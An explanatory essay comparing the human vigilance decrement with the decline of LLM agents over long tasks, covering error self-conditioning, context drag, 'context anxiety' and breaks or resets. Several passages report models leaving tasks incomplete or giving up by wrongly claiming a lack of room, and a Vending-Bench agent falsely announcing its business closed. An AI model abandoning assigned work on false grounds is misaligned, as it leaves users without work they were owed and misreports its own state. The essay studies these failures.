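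Both the length of the run and the errors in the history reduced accuracy. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a clean history. The models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large version of Qwen3) were still nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of errors in it rose. Greater size therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

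The scoring rule is unlikely to explain much of the effect. It accepts a correct addition to a false total, so a model that corrected the total would lose a point, which could exaggerate the decline. But the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and under that condition even the largest ones couldn't reliably add more than about six words in one turn, so they could hardly have re-added a hundred.

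The experiment is good evidence that errors in the record cause more errors. It is weaker evidence of how much they contribute to an ordinary decline, which depends on how many errors a run contains naturally. A model that gets 99 percent of turns right will usually make few or no errors in the first few dozen turns, so self-conditioning can't have much effect until other causes have produced some errors.

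Sinha and colleagues also limited Gemma3 12B to seeing only its most recent turns. The shorter the window, the longer the model kept going. Self-conditioning predicts this, but a shorter window also means a shorter context, so this result alone wouldn't separate self-conditioning from the effect of context length. The method also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

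Asking models to check their previous total at every turn worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks then filled their context. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved. They often failed at the check itself, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while redoing the sum.

### Does thinking solve the problem?

"Thinking" models reason at length in writing before they answer, and their developers use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to correct answers. The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

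Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a history of errors doesn't lead thinking models to make more. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue the text in front of them and more inclined to get the answer right. Or the models may benefit because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since thinking models have both the training and the deletion. Reasoning step by step isn't enough by itself, because Gemma3 models that did so without this training still made more errors after a history of errors. Their earlier reasoning, including its mistakes, also stayed in the context. When the researchers deleted it, the models stopped reasoning altogether, apparently because the context no longer contained any reasoning.

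In support of the second reason, Sinha and colleagues observed that the thinking models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. This is puzzling, because a running total has to start from an earlier total. A model that ignored its past answers would have to add up all the words again, and would then reach the true total. If the previous answer was false, the scoring rule should count that true total as wrong. Perhaps the models used the last answer without saying so, or perhaps the researchers scored this test differently. Either way, the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

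Thinking also doesn't protect models in every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in maths, science, programming and puzzles, with or without incorrect draft solutions in the prompt. They told the models to check each draft before solving the problem. The table shows average accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 maths competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
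|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and on two of the other three maths sets a single wrong draft made almost no difference to GPT-5. But Qwen3-32B did clearly worse on most sets, although it belongs to the family whose thinking models were unaffected by their past errors in the running-sum task. The results may differ between the tasks because a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and the instructions required the model to read it. In the running-sum task, an old wrong total gives no information about the number that goes with the next word.

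Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most tasks. Cheng and colleagues also measured how similar solutions were in a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24. Models that had read a wrong draft wrote solutions closer in structure to the draft's than those they wrote without one, so they weren't just copying the final answer.

Two features of this study limit its relevance to agents. The researchers kept only problems that good open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, where a draft can do the most harm. Most drafts also came from other models, so the results show the effect of errors in the context regardless of their source. In a separate test, though, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers and became less accurate with each round. When the researchers instead took the most common answer from several independent attempts,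 accuracy rose.

### Drifting into a different task

A record of errors can also change which task a model carries out. In the n-back task, which psychologists use to test working memory, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter $n$ places earlier. A previous study found that GPT-3.5 did badly when $n$ was 2 or 3, and concluded that the model had a limited working memory like a person's.

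Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had the models name the earlier letter as well, which showed what they were doing wrong. Each test had 24 letters and followed a full worked example. On the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B did the 1-back task throughout, comparing each letter with the one just before it, so it seems never to have understood the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99 percent of the time. Gemma 2 27B began with the correct task, but from about halfway through, its answers fit the 1-back task better.

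Hu and Lewis suspected that early 1-back answers led Gemma to give more of them. They tested this by inserting 1-back answers into its record. The more they inserted, the more often Gemma's later answers followed the 1-back rule, despite the instructions and the example. Inserting correct answers had a weaker effect.

Gemma was increasingly doing an easier task, and doing it well, whereas a person who is losing vigilance gets worse at the task they are trying to do. A plot of Gemma's average accuracy over time would hide this difference and look like a vigilance decrement. The models Hu and Lewis tested were fairly weak by current standards, and the strongest hardly drifted on the 2-back task.

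In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues reported a similar problem in conversations. When users reveal what they want gradually, models often fill the gaps with assumptions, produce a full answer too early and keep relying on it after new information contradicts it. According to Serval's summary, models that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover.

### Repeating an action that has just failed

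Agents often repeat a tool call that has just failed, even though the error message is in their context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how a record of the failure changes the probability of the same call in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible actions, the models gave the failing call a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 afterwards.

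The models might have misunderstood the error message, or the mere presence of the call in the context might have made it more likely. Gumaan separated these by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. In symbols, if $C$ is the context before the attempt and $a$ is the failing call, the total change is

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{p(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{p(a \mid C)}}_{\text{effect of the text}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{p(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}}_{\text{effect of the message}}$$

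The first term accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The error message made little difference, and adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt and trying again produced the most repeats of the same mistake. The deletion returned the context to what it was before the failure, so a model that always picked the most probable action made the same mistake again. Clearing an agent's record therefore does not guarantee better results, even if the record was causing harm. Gumaan's models were far smaller than those companies use for serious agents, and larger models may make better use of error messages.

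### Inherited errors in longer tasks

Serval created an inherited error by changing one of Qwen3-8B's answers in the ledger task so that the record counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number. Each count was correct given the one before it, so the model made no new errors. When Serval put the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

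Many failures in long tasks seem to come from earlier errors being carried forward. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies the errors that models made during long data analyses. The most common error specific to long tasks was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model had to carry out a standard algorithm through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the last. Every failed run stemmed from a single original error. Self-conditioning doesn't seem to have mattered much in this task, because if that error had made the model less accurate, more new errors should have followed.

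### Evidence from agents at work

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three sets of agent tasks, using other researchers' notes on what went wrong. They estimate that about 20 percent of failures in GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33 percent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, because Sinha and colleagues were looking for signs of their own hypothesis and an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may lack the ability to solve the task.

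The same doubt applies to Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents made many more errors right after an incorrect step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise reports that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. To show that the first error causes the second, researchers would have to change the record while keeping the task the same, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

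Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, tries to measure the harm from two published success rates. A commercial coding agent solved 76.1 percent of software problems at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If the attempts were independent, it should have solved 98.6 percent within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context, and calculates that they made errors at each step seven times as likely. But hard problems would cause a shortfall too, since an agent that fails to solve one once will probably fail again. Yang's data also include an agent that started each attempt with a fresh context. It solved 33.2 percent of problems at the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five, against the 86.7 percent that independence predicts, which is a larger shortfall even though its context contained no earlier failures.

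Agents also recover from many of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 runs in which agents used computers or websites, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help, typically within two or three steps. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5 percent of errors of a different type.

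Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from an error helps agents deal with similar ones. That would fit the idea that models continue the pattern in their context, because an error followed by its correction is a useful example to continue. But some types of error, such as clicking on the wrong box, are easier to fix, and an agent that fixes one will probably fix the next. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that any error in the record leads to more and more errors.

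A direct test of this view would be to clear agents' records while they work and see whether they improve. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, with 20 attempts per condition. A fresh context changed how the agents failed but didn't help them succeed. At most one of the 20 attempts succeeded in each condition, so the tasks were too hard for the test to reveal much.

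### How people respond to their own errors

Sinha and colleagues contrast their models with people, who usually get faster and more accurate as they repeat a task. People improve most at the start and keep much of the improvement the next day. Practised people can still lose concentration over a long watch and show the vigilance decrement, but their earlier errors don't normally lead them to make more.

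People also tend to slow down after a mistake. Patrick Rabbitt reported this in 1966 from experiments in which people pressed one of several keys as fast as they could, and many researchers have since found the same. Studies disagree about whether people are also more accurate after an error, as extra caution would suggest. Some of the slowing may be a reaction to surprise. In 2009 Wim Notebaert and colleagues made a task so hard that correct answers were rarer than errors, and people then slowed down after correct answers. A model that answers directly can't slow down, because it does about the same amount of computation for each token. A thinking model can write more reasoning after an error, which may be one reason why thinking helps.

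Human errors sometimes reinforce themselves. Amy Beth Warriner and Karin Humphreys found in 2008 that people who struggled longer to recall a word on the tip of their tongue were more likely to get stuck on the same word two days later, apparently because they had practised failing to recall it. Cheng and colleagues compare their results to anchoring, in which a number or suggestion continues to influence people's judgement after they learn it is worthless.

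Vigilance research has a closer parallel, sometimes called the vicious circle hypothesis. Observers who miss a signal usually don't find out, so they come to believe that signals are rarer than they are. They demand more evidence before reporting one, miss more signals and lower their estimate of the signal rate again. As in self-conditioning, earlier errors distort the evidence that guides later responses.

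However, the circle would have only a weak effect on a sensible observer. The observer in the earlier example detects 90 percent of signals with a $d'$ of 2.93. If signals seem 10 percent rarer than they are, the best response is to raise the cut-off by $\ln(1/0.9)/2.93$, or about 0.04 standard deviations. When this calculation is repeated until the result stops changing, the detection rate is about 89 percent. Any false alarms that the observer took for real signals would raise the estimate of how common signals are. The circle could produce a drop of ten points only if people reacted much more strongly than they should.

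Feedback should break the circle, because observers who learn of their misses can correct their estimate of how common signals are. In Mackworth's tests, feedback reduced or eliminated the decrement, though it may also have made people try harder. It helped the models much less. Most of Cheng and colleagues' models still did worse after reading a draft that the prompt labelled as wrong, and Gumaan's small models became more likely to repeat a call after reading that it had failed.

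## The view that agents show something like fatigue

The explanations so far are mostly about mistakes, but late in a long run agents may also write less, take shortcuts or stop before finishing the work. Tired people do the same, and they can usually carry on after a rest.

The best case for describing the agents' decline as fatigue is that agents on long runs can produce worse output, do less work and stop early, and that resetting the context sometimes helps. The word can apply to the run even if the model itself doesn't wear out, because whatever builds up is in the context and disappears when the software clears it.

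### The Fatigue Index

Marwah and colleagues have tried to measure such a state while a model is writing. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals:

- Attention loss is the share of attention that the model's last layer does not give to the start of the prompt (up to 64 tokens).
- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The index treats values between 3.8 and 5.0 as healthy and penalises anything outside that range.
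- Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

After scaling attention loss ($a$), entropy deviation ($e$) and drift ($d$) to lie between 0 and 1, they compute

$$\text{FI} = 0.40\,a + 0.35\,e + 0.25\,d$$

Suppose a model gives 5 percent of its attention to the start of the prompt, so $a$ is 0.95. Its entropy is 1.9, half the lower limit of the healthy range, so $e$ is 0.5. Its drift is at the maximum of the scale, so $d$ is 1. The index is then about 0.8.

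Marwah and colleagues tested the index mainly on OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, using 27,405 outputs of up to 120 tokens. The index rose sharply over the first five tokens, then more slowly. It also separated very repetitive outputs from the rest. They measured this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen repetitive output has a higher index than a randomly chosen other output. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The paper reports 0.95 in the abstract, 0.978 in the text and 0.976 in the results table, but these differences are too small to matter.

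More importantly, Marwah and colleagues say in the abstract that the index predicts "task degradation", but they tested only whether an output was in the most repetitive quarter. Once a model is repeating itself, the next token is easy to predict, so entropy falls and the index rises almost by construction. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.954, while attention loss, which has the largest weight in the index, had an AUROC of only 0.307. Taken at face value, the second figure means that the model usually attended more to the prompt in the repetitive outputs than in the others. Marwah and colleagues accept that entropy and repetition overlap, and they defend the weight on attention by arguing that attention is important for following instructions.

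The index also gives little early warning. Its correlation with repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86 over whole outputs, but only around 0.4 when calculated from just the first 20 tokens.

The scale is hard to interpret too. Marwah and colleagues set the alarm at 0.50, but the average index was above 0.80 on all three sets of questions. They also compared entropy and drift in nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, and all nine had an average entropy below their healthy range. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier demonstration of the index, puts the healthy range at 1.5 to 3.0. Falcon-7B-Instruct, which appears in both papers, had an average entropy of about 3.4 in the nine-model comparison, which is below the later paper's healthy range but above the one in *Chatsparent*.

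If the index measured something like tiredness, it should rise because of the work the model has done. Marwah and colleagues added neutral filler to the prompt and followed the model for 60 steps. With a context of 192 tokens, the model kept a fair amount of attention on the start of the prompt. With 1,446 tokens, that attention was close to zero from the first step, before the model had written anything. This looks like the attention dilution described earlier, which depends on the length of the text rather than on work.

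*Chatsparent* also tested some equivalents of a break. Rebuilding the context every 50 tokens lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.34, and adding a short check of the model's focus every 30 tokens lowered it to 0.31. But these figures come from a single question, and the demonstration reports no measure of whether the answer improved.

In a plain-language summary, Marwah and colleagues say they borrowed the term "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy, and they warn in their paper against taking it literally. The index does seem able to detect repetition in short outputs from a small model, but it hasn't been tested on agents that use tools for hours.

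### Shorter responses over six hours

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs by much stronger models in *Humanize MLE Agents*. They gave six agents 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with three attempts at each and up to six hours per attempt. The agents had to build a working solution and then keep improving it. The table shows the average number of tokens the agents wrote per response.

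| Model | Hours 0–2 | Hours 3–5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,008 | 555 | -45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 658 | 389 | -41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,138 | 696 | -38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 337 | 214 | -36.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 586 | 390 | -33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 682 | 479 | -29.8% |

Scores also improved more slowly as the hours passed. Li and colleagues expected agents to reason more as improvements became harder to find, but output per response, their proxy for how intensively an agent reasons, fell in all six agents. They call this "long-horizon deceleration".

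This is better evidence for something like fatigue than the index, because the models are recent and the work is realistic. But shorter responses don't necessarily mean less effort. At the start an agent may need to write a whole program, while later it can change a few lines and rerun it. It may also spend more of its turns checking whether a model has finished training. Suppose an agent always writes 600 tokens when working on the solution and 100 when checking on a training run. If checks rise from 10 to 50 percent of its turns, its average response falls from 550 tokens to 350, or by 36 percent, even though each kind of response is as long as before.

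The agent may also have run out of good ideas. Most of the gains in these competitions come early, and an agent has less to write about when few promising changes are left. Agents could finish before the six hours ended, so the late averages cover only the runs that were still going.

### Fresh sessions and a second agent

Li and colleagues then had two agents take turns on the same files. After at most five experiments, the software cleared the context and handed the work to the other agent. In the last 15 minutes, one agent reviewed all the candidate solutions and chose which to submit.

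In hours 3 to 5, the alternating agents wrote responses 86.4 percent as long as their early ones, compared with 60.7 percent for the same models working alone. They also won more medals, which Kaggle awards for a high place in a competition. The best arrangement, Claude Opus 5 followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, won a medal in 78.2 percent of competitions, while Opus alone won one in 72.4 percent. Each of the six arrangements beat the better of its two models working alone, by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points.

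If agents tire, the reset could work like a rest break. But each handover also brought in a different model, which might notice things the first had missed. A model taking turns with a fresh copy of itself would have been a better comparison. The final review also helped, raising the number of medals in 450 of the runs from 311 to 319, or by 1.8 percentage points. The average gain over the better member of the pair was only about 2.7 points.

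Changing how often the agents swapped gives some evidence against rest as the explanation. The table shows the results when GPT-5.6 Sol went first and Kimi K3 second.

| Arrangement | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| Swap after 1 experiment | 65.3% |
| Swap after 3 experiments | 66.7% |
| Swap after 5 experiments | 70.7% |
| Swap only when an agent stops by itself | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 68.0% |

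More breaks didn't help. The agents did best without a limit, when GPT usually worked for nearly the whole six hours. With 15 minutes to go, Kimi had taken part in only 19 of the 75 competitions. Each arrangement was run only once, and the difference between 70.7 and 77.3 percent is five competitions, so luck could explain much of it. Frequent handovers also take time, because each agent has to work out what the other has done.

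When Kimi went first, the limit of five experiments did raise the share of medals, from 56.0 to 66.7 percent. Kimi is weaker than GPT on these tasks, so the limit probably helped by bringing GPT in sooner.

The way sessions ended is more informative. Among sessions that the deadline did not cut short, agents stopped on their own before their fifth experiment in 12.8 percent of first sessions and 60.3 percent of later ones. The later sessions began with an empty context, so nothing from an agent's earlier work could have built up there, but they started from a solution that was already good. A shortage of promising ideas explains the early stopping better than fatigue does.

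Li and colleagues describe individual cases that give mixed evidence. In a competition to predict volcanic eruptions, GPT and Opus returned from breaks five times in total. After four of these breaks, the model's responses were 1.6 to 3.6 times as long as they had been just before. That could be recovery, or the extra writing an agent needs to get back into a project. In a competition to improve smartphone positioning, Kimi's responses were shorter after a break, at about 850 tokens instead of 1,010. It then cut the best error so far from 4.29 to 2.77 and won a medal. Response length is therefore a poor guide to how useful an agent's work is.

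### Hurrying as the context fills

Developers have also seen agents rush or stop early as they approach the limit of their context, which the developers call "context anxiety". Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes it in Devin, the company's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and when it estimated that it was near the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop this, so the developers repeated them at the end.

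Cognition also found that the model worked normally when they turned on a version with room for a million tokens but never let it use more than 200,000. They give no figures for this, but the agent could do the same amount of work as before, and only the apparent space left had changed. The behaviour therefore seems to depend on how much room is left rather than on how much the agent has already done, as tiredness would. It is closer to a judge avoiding a long case just before lunch.

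Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 while building software with long-running agents. Summarising the older part of the context didn't fix it, so the developers had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with notes on the state of the work. Opus 4.5, the next model they used, mostly didn't do it. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Opus 4.5's context also filled up as it worked, so a full context doesn't make this behaviour inevitable.

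Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied a related problem using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits, but some models gave up and said the solution would be too long. The table shows how often models failed for this reason.

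| Model | Share of failures due to giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Each puzzle was a new task, so the models were reacting to the work ahead of them, not to hours of work already done. When models expressed this kind of worry, they overestimated the tokens needed by about 24 percent. Otherwise, they underestimated them by 19 percent. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that bad estimates lead models to give up. But they asked models for the estimates after each attempt, so giving up may have influenced the estimates instead.

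Withdrawn effort doesn't explain all of the results. When models expressed the worry but still solved the puzzle, they used 54 percent more tokens, after adjustment for the model and the number of disks. An agent saving effort should have used fewer.

More recent models still differ in what they do near a limit. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four models a tool for shortening their own history and had them answer questions about US government finances. When warned that they were running short of space under a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer, while the other three models usually shortened their history and carried on. Opus may have been sensible to finish, since the limit was real and a run that kept exceeding it counted as a failure.

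Some models also shortened their history long before they had to. The original instructions told them to consider doing so only once the context was 85 percent full. Without that instruction, and with a 128,000-token context, Kimi K3 typically first shortened its history at 29 percent instead of about 84, and Opus 5.5 did so at 16 percent. At this context size and above, Kimi scored about 8 points lower than when the software shortened the history automatically. Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too. A single instruction delayed it, which would be surprising if the models had run out of some capacity.

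### Breakdowns in a simulated business

The most dramatic examples come from *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by Backlund and Petersson in which an agent orders products and restocks a simulated vending machine, keeping the business going for as long as possible. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. It assumed its orders had arrived before they had, and then couldn't restock the machine.

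The agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and sent increasingly urgent emails. It then announced that the business had closed because of a "complete system failure". The simulation kept charging fees, so the agent sent another email, marked as an emergency, about unauthorised charges after the closure.

The agent's breakdown looks more like the inherited errors described earlier than the result of long work, although Backlund and Petersson describe the agent as "stressed", in quotation marks, and a person who wrote such emails might well be exhausted. The trouble began with a mistake about delivery dates, and each later step followed from treating that mistake as true. The closure notice is message 245 of 1,076 in the log, so the agent had broken down within the first quarter of the run.

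Vending-Bench now has two longer or harder versions. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts for a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each running one machine. Tests like these mainly measure how much money the business makes, and a poor final balance doesn't show whether the agent got worse over time or managed badly from the first day.

### Withdrawn effort or a learned habit

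Training could easily produce an agent that hurries near its context limit. Suppose an agent in training earns a reward only if it gives a correct answer before its context is full. Near the limit, a quick answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. A careful answer has a 90 percent chance if it fits, but only half of careful answers fit, so the overall chance is 45 percent. Hurrying is therefore the better choice near the limit, while a careful answer is better when there is plenty of room. An agent that learned this would do well in training, but it would also cut its work short whenever it underestimated the space it had left.

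Some evidence supports this explanation. Devoto and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs during training, which may have taught the model to save tokens even when it doesn't need to. Igbinedion and colleagues found that training a model on successful solutions that contained no worries about length reduced the behaviour by more than half. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 is also consistent with a habit that training can remove. But the companies publish too little about their training to show where the habit came from.

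A learned habit could still be a form of withdrawn effort in the functional sense. On the opportunity-cost account, people ease off when their minds could be doing something more valuable. An agent does not daydream, but the tokens it uses on one step are not available for the next, and its training may have penalized long responses. An agent that does less to save tokens would be withdrawing effort for a comparable reason, even though nothing in it resembles feeling tired.

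If that comparison holds, the agent's effort should depend on what it stands to gain or lose. People who risked losing $18 over a single mistake kept up their attention for ten minutes, at least after they had practised the task. None of these studies of agents changed the stakes in this way. Cognition's trick shows that an agent's effort can depend on how much space it seems to have left, but an agent could follow a fixed rule about space without weighing the value of the work.

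## Tests that tell the explanations apart

An experiment can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Such experiments on people have been hard to find. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still list the cause of the human decrement as one of the field's central problems, after more than 75 years of research. Agents should be easier to study, because researchers can copy them, rewrite their records and run them hundreds of times from the same starting point.

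### What each explanation predicts

The tables below list seven changes an experimenter could make to a long task, with the effect each explanation predicts. The predictions are about accuracy on single items, not success on the whole task. The first table covers people.

| Change | Depletion | Underload | Effort weighing | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, nothing else changed | Recovery, greater after longer pauses | Recovery, even after short pauses | Recovery, even after short pauses | Often some recovery, but not in every task |
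| Context reset | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | None |
| Rarer signals | Little change | Faster decline | Faster decline, as watching pays less | Little effect in comparisons between studies |
| Higher event rate | Faster decline | Slower decline | Faster decline, as watching takes more effort | Faster decline in some tasks |
| More load | Faster decline | Slower decline | Faster decline | Conflicting |
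| Reward or urgent instruction | Brief recovery at most | Recovery while it holds people's interest | Recovery without rest | Recovery, often partial or brief |
| Accurate feedback on past responses | No recovery | Recovery if it adds interest | Recovery if it makes people care more | Smaller decline or none |

The second table covers agents. Event rate has no exact equivalent for them, because a model doesn't experience the gap between one message and the next. The closest equivalent is the number of items the model must judge in one reply.

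| Change | Constant error rate | Long context | Earlier errors | Fatigue-like state | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, nothing else changed | No change | No change | No change | No change | No direct test |
| Context reset | No change | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | Mixed |
| Rarer signals | No change | No change | More misses, if models also copy their past "no" answers | Unclear | No test that counts hits and false alarms |
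| More items per reply | No change | Decline as the text grows | Decline once errors appear | Decline | Worse results on longer problems |
| More load | More errors, but no decline | Faster decline if the task relies more on old text | Faster decline, as more errors build up | Faster decline | Faster decline in the running-sum task |
| Reward or urgent instruction | Same effect early and late | Same effect early and late | Same effect early and late | Larger effect late, if the agent is easing off | No direct test |
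| Errors added to the history, same length | No change | No change | More errors | Unclear | More errors in many models |

The column for the fatigue-like state is the hardest to fill in, because supporters of that explanation haven't said exactly what should relieve the state. Its entries are based on the assumption that the state builds up as the text does and disappears when the software clears the text.

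A context reset can't distinguish between three of the four explanations, because all three predict that it will help. Rewriting the history while keeping its length the same, as Sinha and colleagues did, separates the explanations much better. For people, the most useful test is offering a reward, because only effort weighing clearly predicts that performance will recover without rest.

### How much rest people need

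All three human accounts predict that a break will help, but they differ on how long it needs to be. On the depletion account, people have to wait for a store to refill, and the equation given earlier provides a rough estimate of how long that takes. If people suffer half of their eventual loss in the first 15 minutes, as in Teichner's average, the equation implies that every 15 minutes of rest restores half of whatever is still missing. A half-hour break would restore 75 percent of the loss, a five-minute break about 21 percent, and a one-minute break less than 5 percent.

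Much shorter breaks seem to work better than this. In the experiment with rotating striped patches, Martin and colleagues gave people one minute between blocks, and performance improved after each break. They suggest that very short breaks reduce mind wandering by briefly raising motivation. *The vigilance decrement* also describes an early study in which people responded more and more slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, until an interruption at 40 minutes sped them up.

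A diversion may prevent the decline even if it gives people no rest. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that a goal weakens if it stays active for too long, much as people stop noticing a constant sensation. They called this goal habituation. If they were right, briefly dropping the goal and then resuming it should prevent the decline.

*Give Me a Break* (2011), a University of Illinois study, had people do a repetitive visual task while remembering some digits. The experiment lasted about an hour and had 84 participants in four groups. One group briefly left the visual task twice to respond to digits, and its performance didn't drop. The other three groups got worse. People who had to remember digits but only recalled them at the end declined steeply, so the memory task itself didn't help.

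Ariga and Lleras call this a direct challenge to the depletion account. The result is hard to reconcile with a store that takes minutes to refill. But the four groups had only about 21 people each, 84 in total, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on such brief diversions to prevent the decrement.

Helton and Russell tested whether it matters what people do during a break. In their second experiment, partway through a watch for visual signals, people either rested, watched for letters, did a spatial memory task, did a verbal memory task, or carried on with the original watch. Afterwards, those who had rested did best and those who had carried on did worst, with the other three groups in between.

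Goal habituation can explain why switching to another task was better than carrying on, because every switch gave people a chance to drop the original goal, but it can't explain why resting was better still. The depletion account explains this order more easily, because the other tasks used some of the same resources as the watch. Effort weighing could also explain it if people found resting the most pleasant option. To separate depletion from effort weighing, researchers would need an enjoyable diversion that uses the same resources as the watch.

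Sometimes rest doesn't help. In *Face matching in a long task*, people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They started just over 80 percent correct. By the 25th block, they correctly judged only half of the pairs that showed different people, because they increasingly answered "same". One group had four enforced five-minute breaks but was no more accurate than a control group without them.

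The researchers suggest that people had lost the ability to tell faces apart. A change in response criterion could also explain the growing preference for "same", and rest wouldn't necessarily reverse a habit of answering one way. In breast screening, however, a break did partly reverse the readers' shift towards recalling fewer women.

A smaller experiment also found no clear recovery. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people worked for three ten-minute blocks, took a break, then did a fourth. Their sensitivity was lower in the third block than in the first, and after the break it was still below its starting level. Half had a heavier load, which lowered their sensitivity overall but didn't make it fall detectably faster. With only about 32 people, the study could easily have missed a modest recovery after the break or a modest effect of load on the rate of decline.

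*Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, helps explain why results differ. Short breaks reliably made people feel more energetic and less tired. The breaks improved performance on clerical and creative work, but not significantly on mentally demanding tasks. Longer breaks helped performance more, as the depletion account predicts. People can feel rested before their performance has recovered, so how tired they feel is a poor measure of the decrement.

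The length of a break may matter more than what people look at during it. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis that included five vigilance experiments and found no evidence that pictures of nature restored people more than control conditions did. According to the paper, the best way to structure breaks is an open question.

Interruptions also complicate experiments on motivation. In *Response conflicts in visually guided movements under mental fatigue*, tired people did better after reading a motivational message for 20 seconds. The researchers considered the pause too short to explain the improvement, citing evidence that breaks of under ten minutes rarely improve mental performance. The results with one-minute breaks and digit diversions weaken that argument. Comparison with a group that looked at a blank screen for 20 seconds would show how much the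 message itself contributed. Mackworth's telephone call had the same problem, since it also interrupted the task.

### Pauses and resets for agents

A break gives people rest but doesn't erase their memory of the task. With agents, researchers can test the effects of a pause and a loss of memory separately. An idle pause leaves the context unchanged, and since the model has nothing that recovers with time, the pause shouldn't affect the quality of its next step. A reset clears the context without requiring a pause.

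If an agent improved after an idle pause, the cause would probably be outside the model. The provider might have fixed a server, or a program the agent was waiting for might have finished. An outside cause could also make the agent worse, as happened to Claude Code when a bug made it drop its reasoning after an idle hour.

Resets had mixed results in the earlier studies of summaries and handovers. A reset can remove errors or clutter, but it can also remove information the agent still needs. Most tests measure only the net effect.

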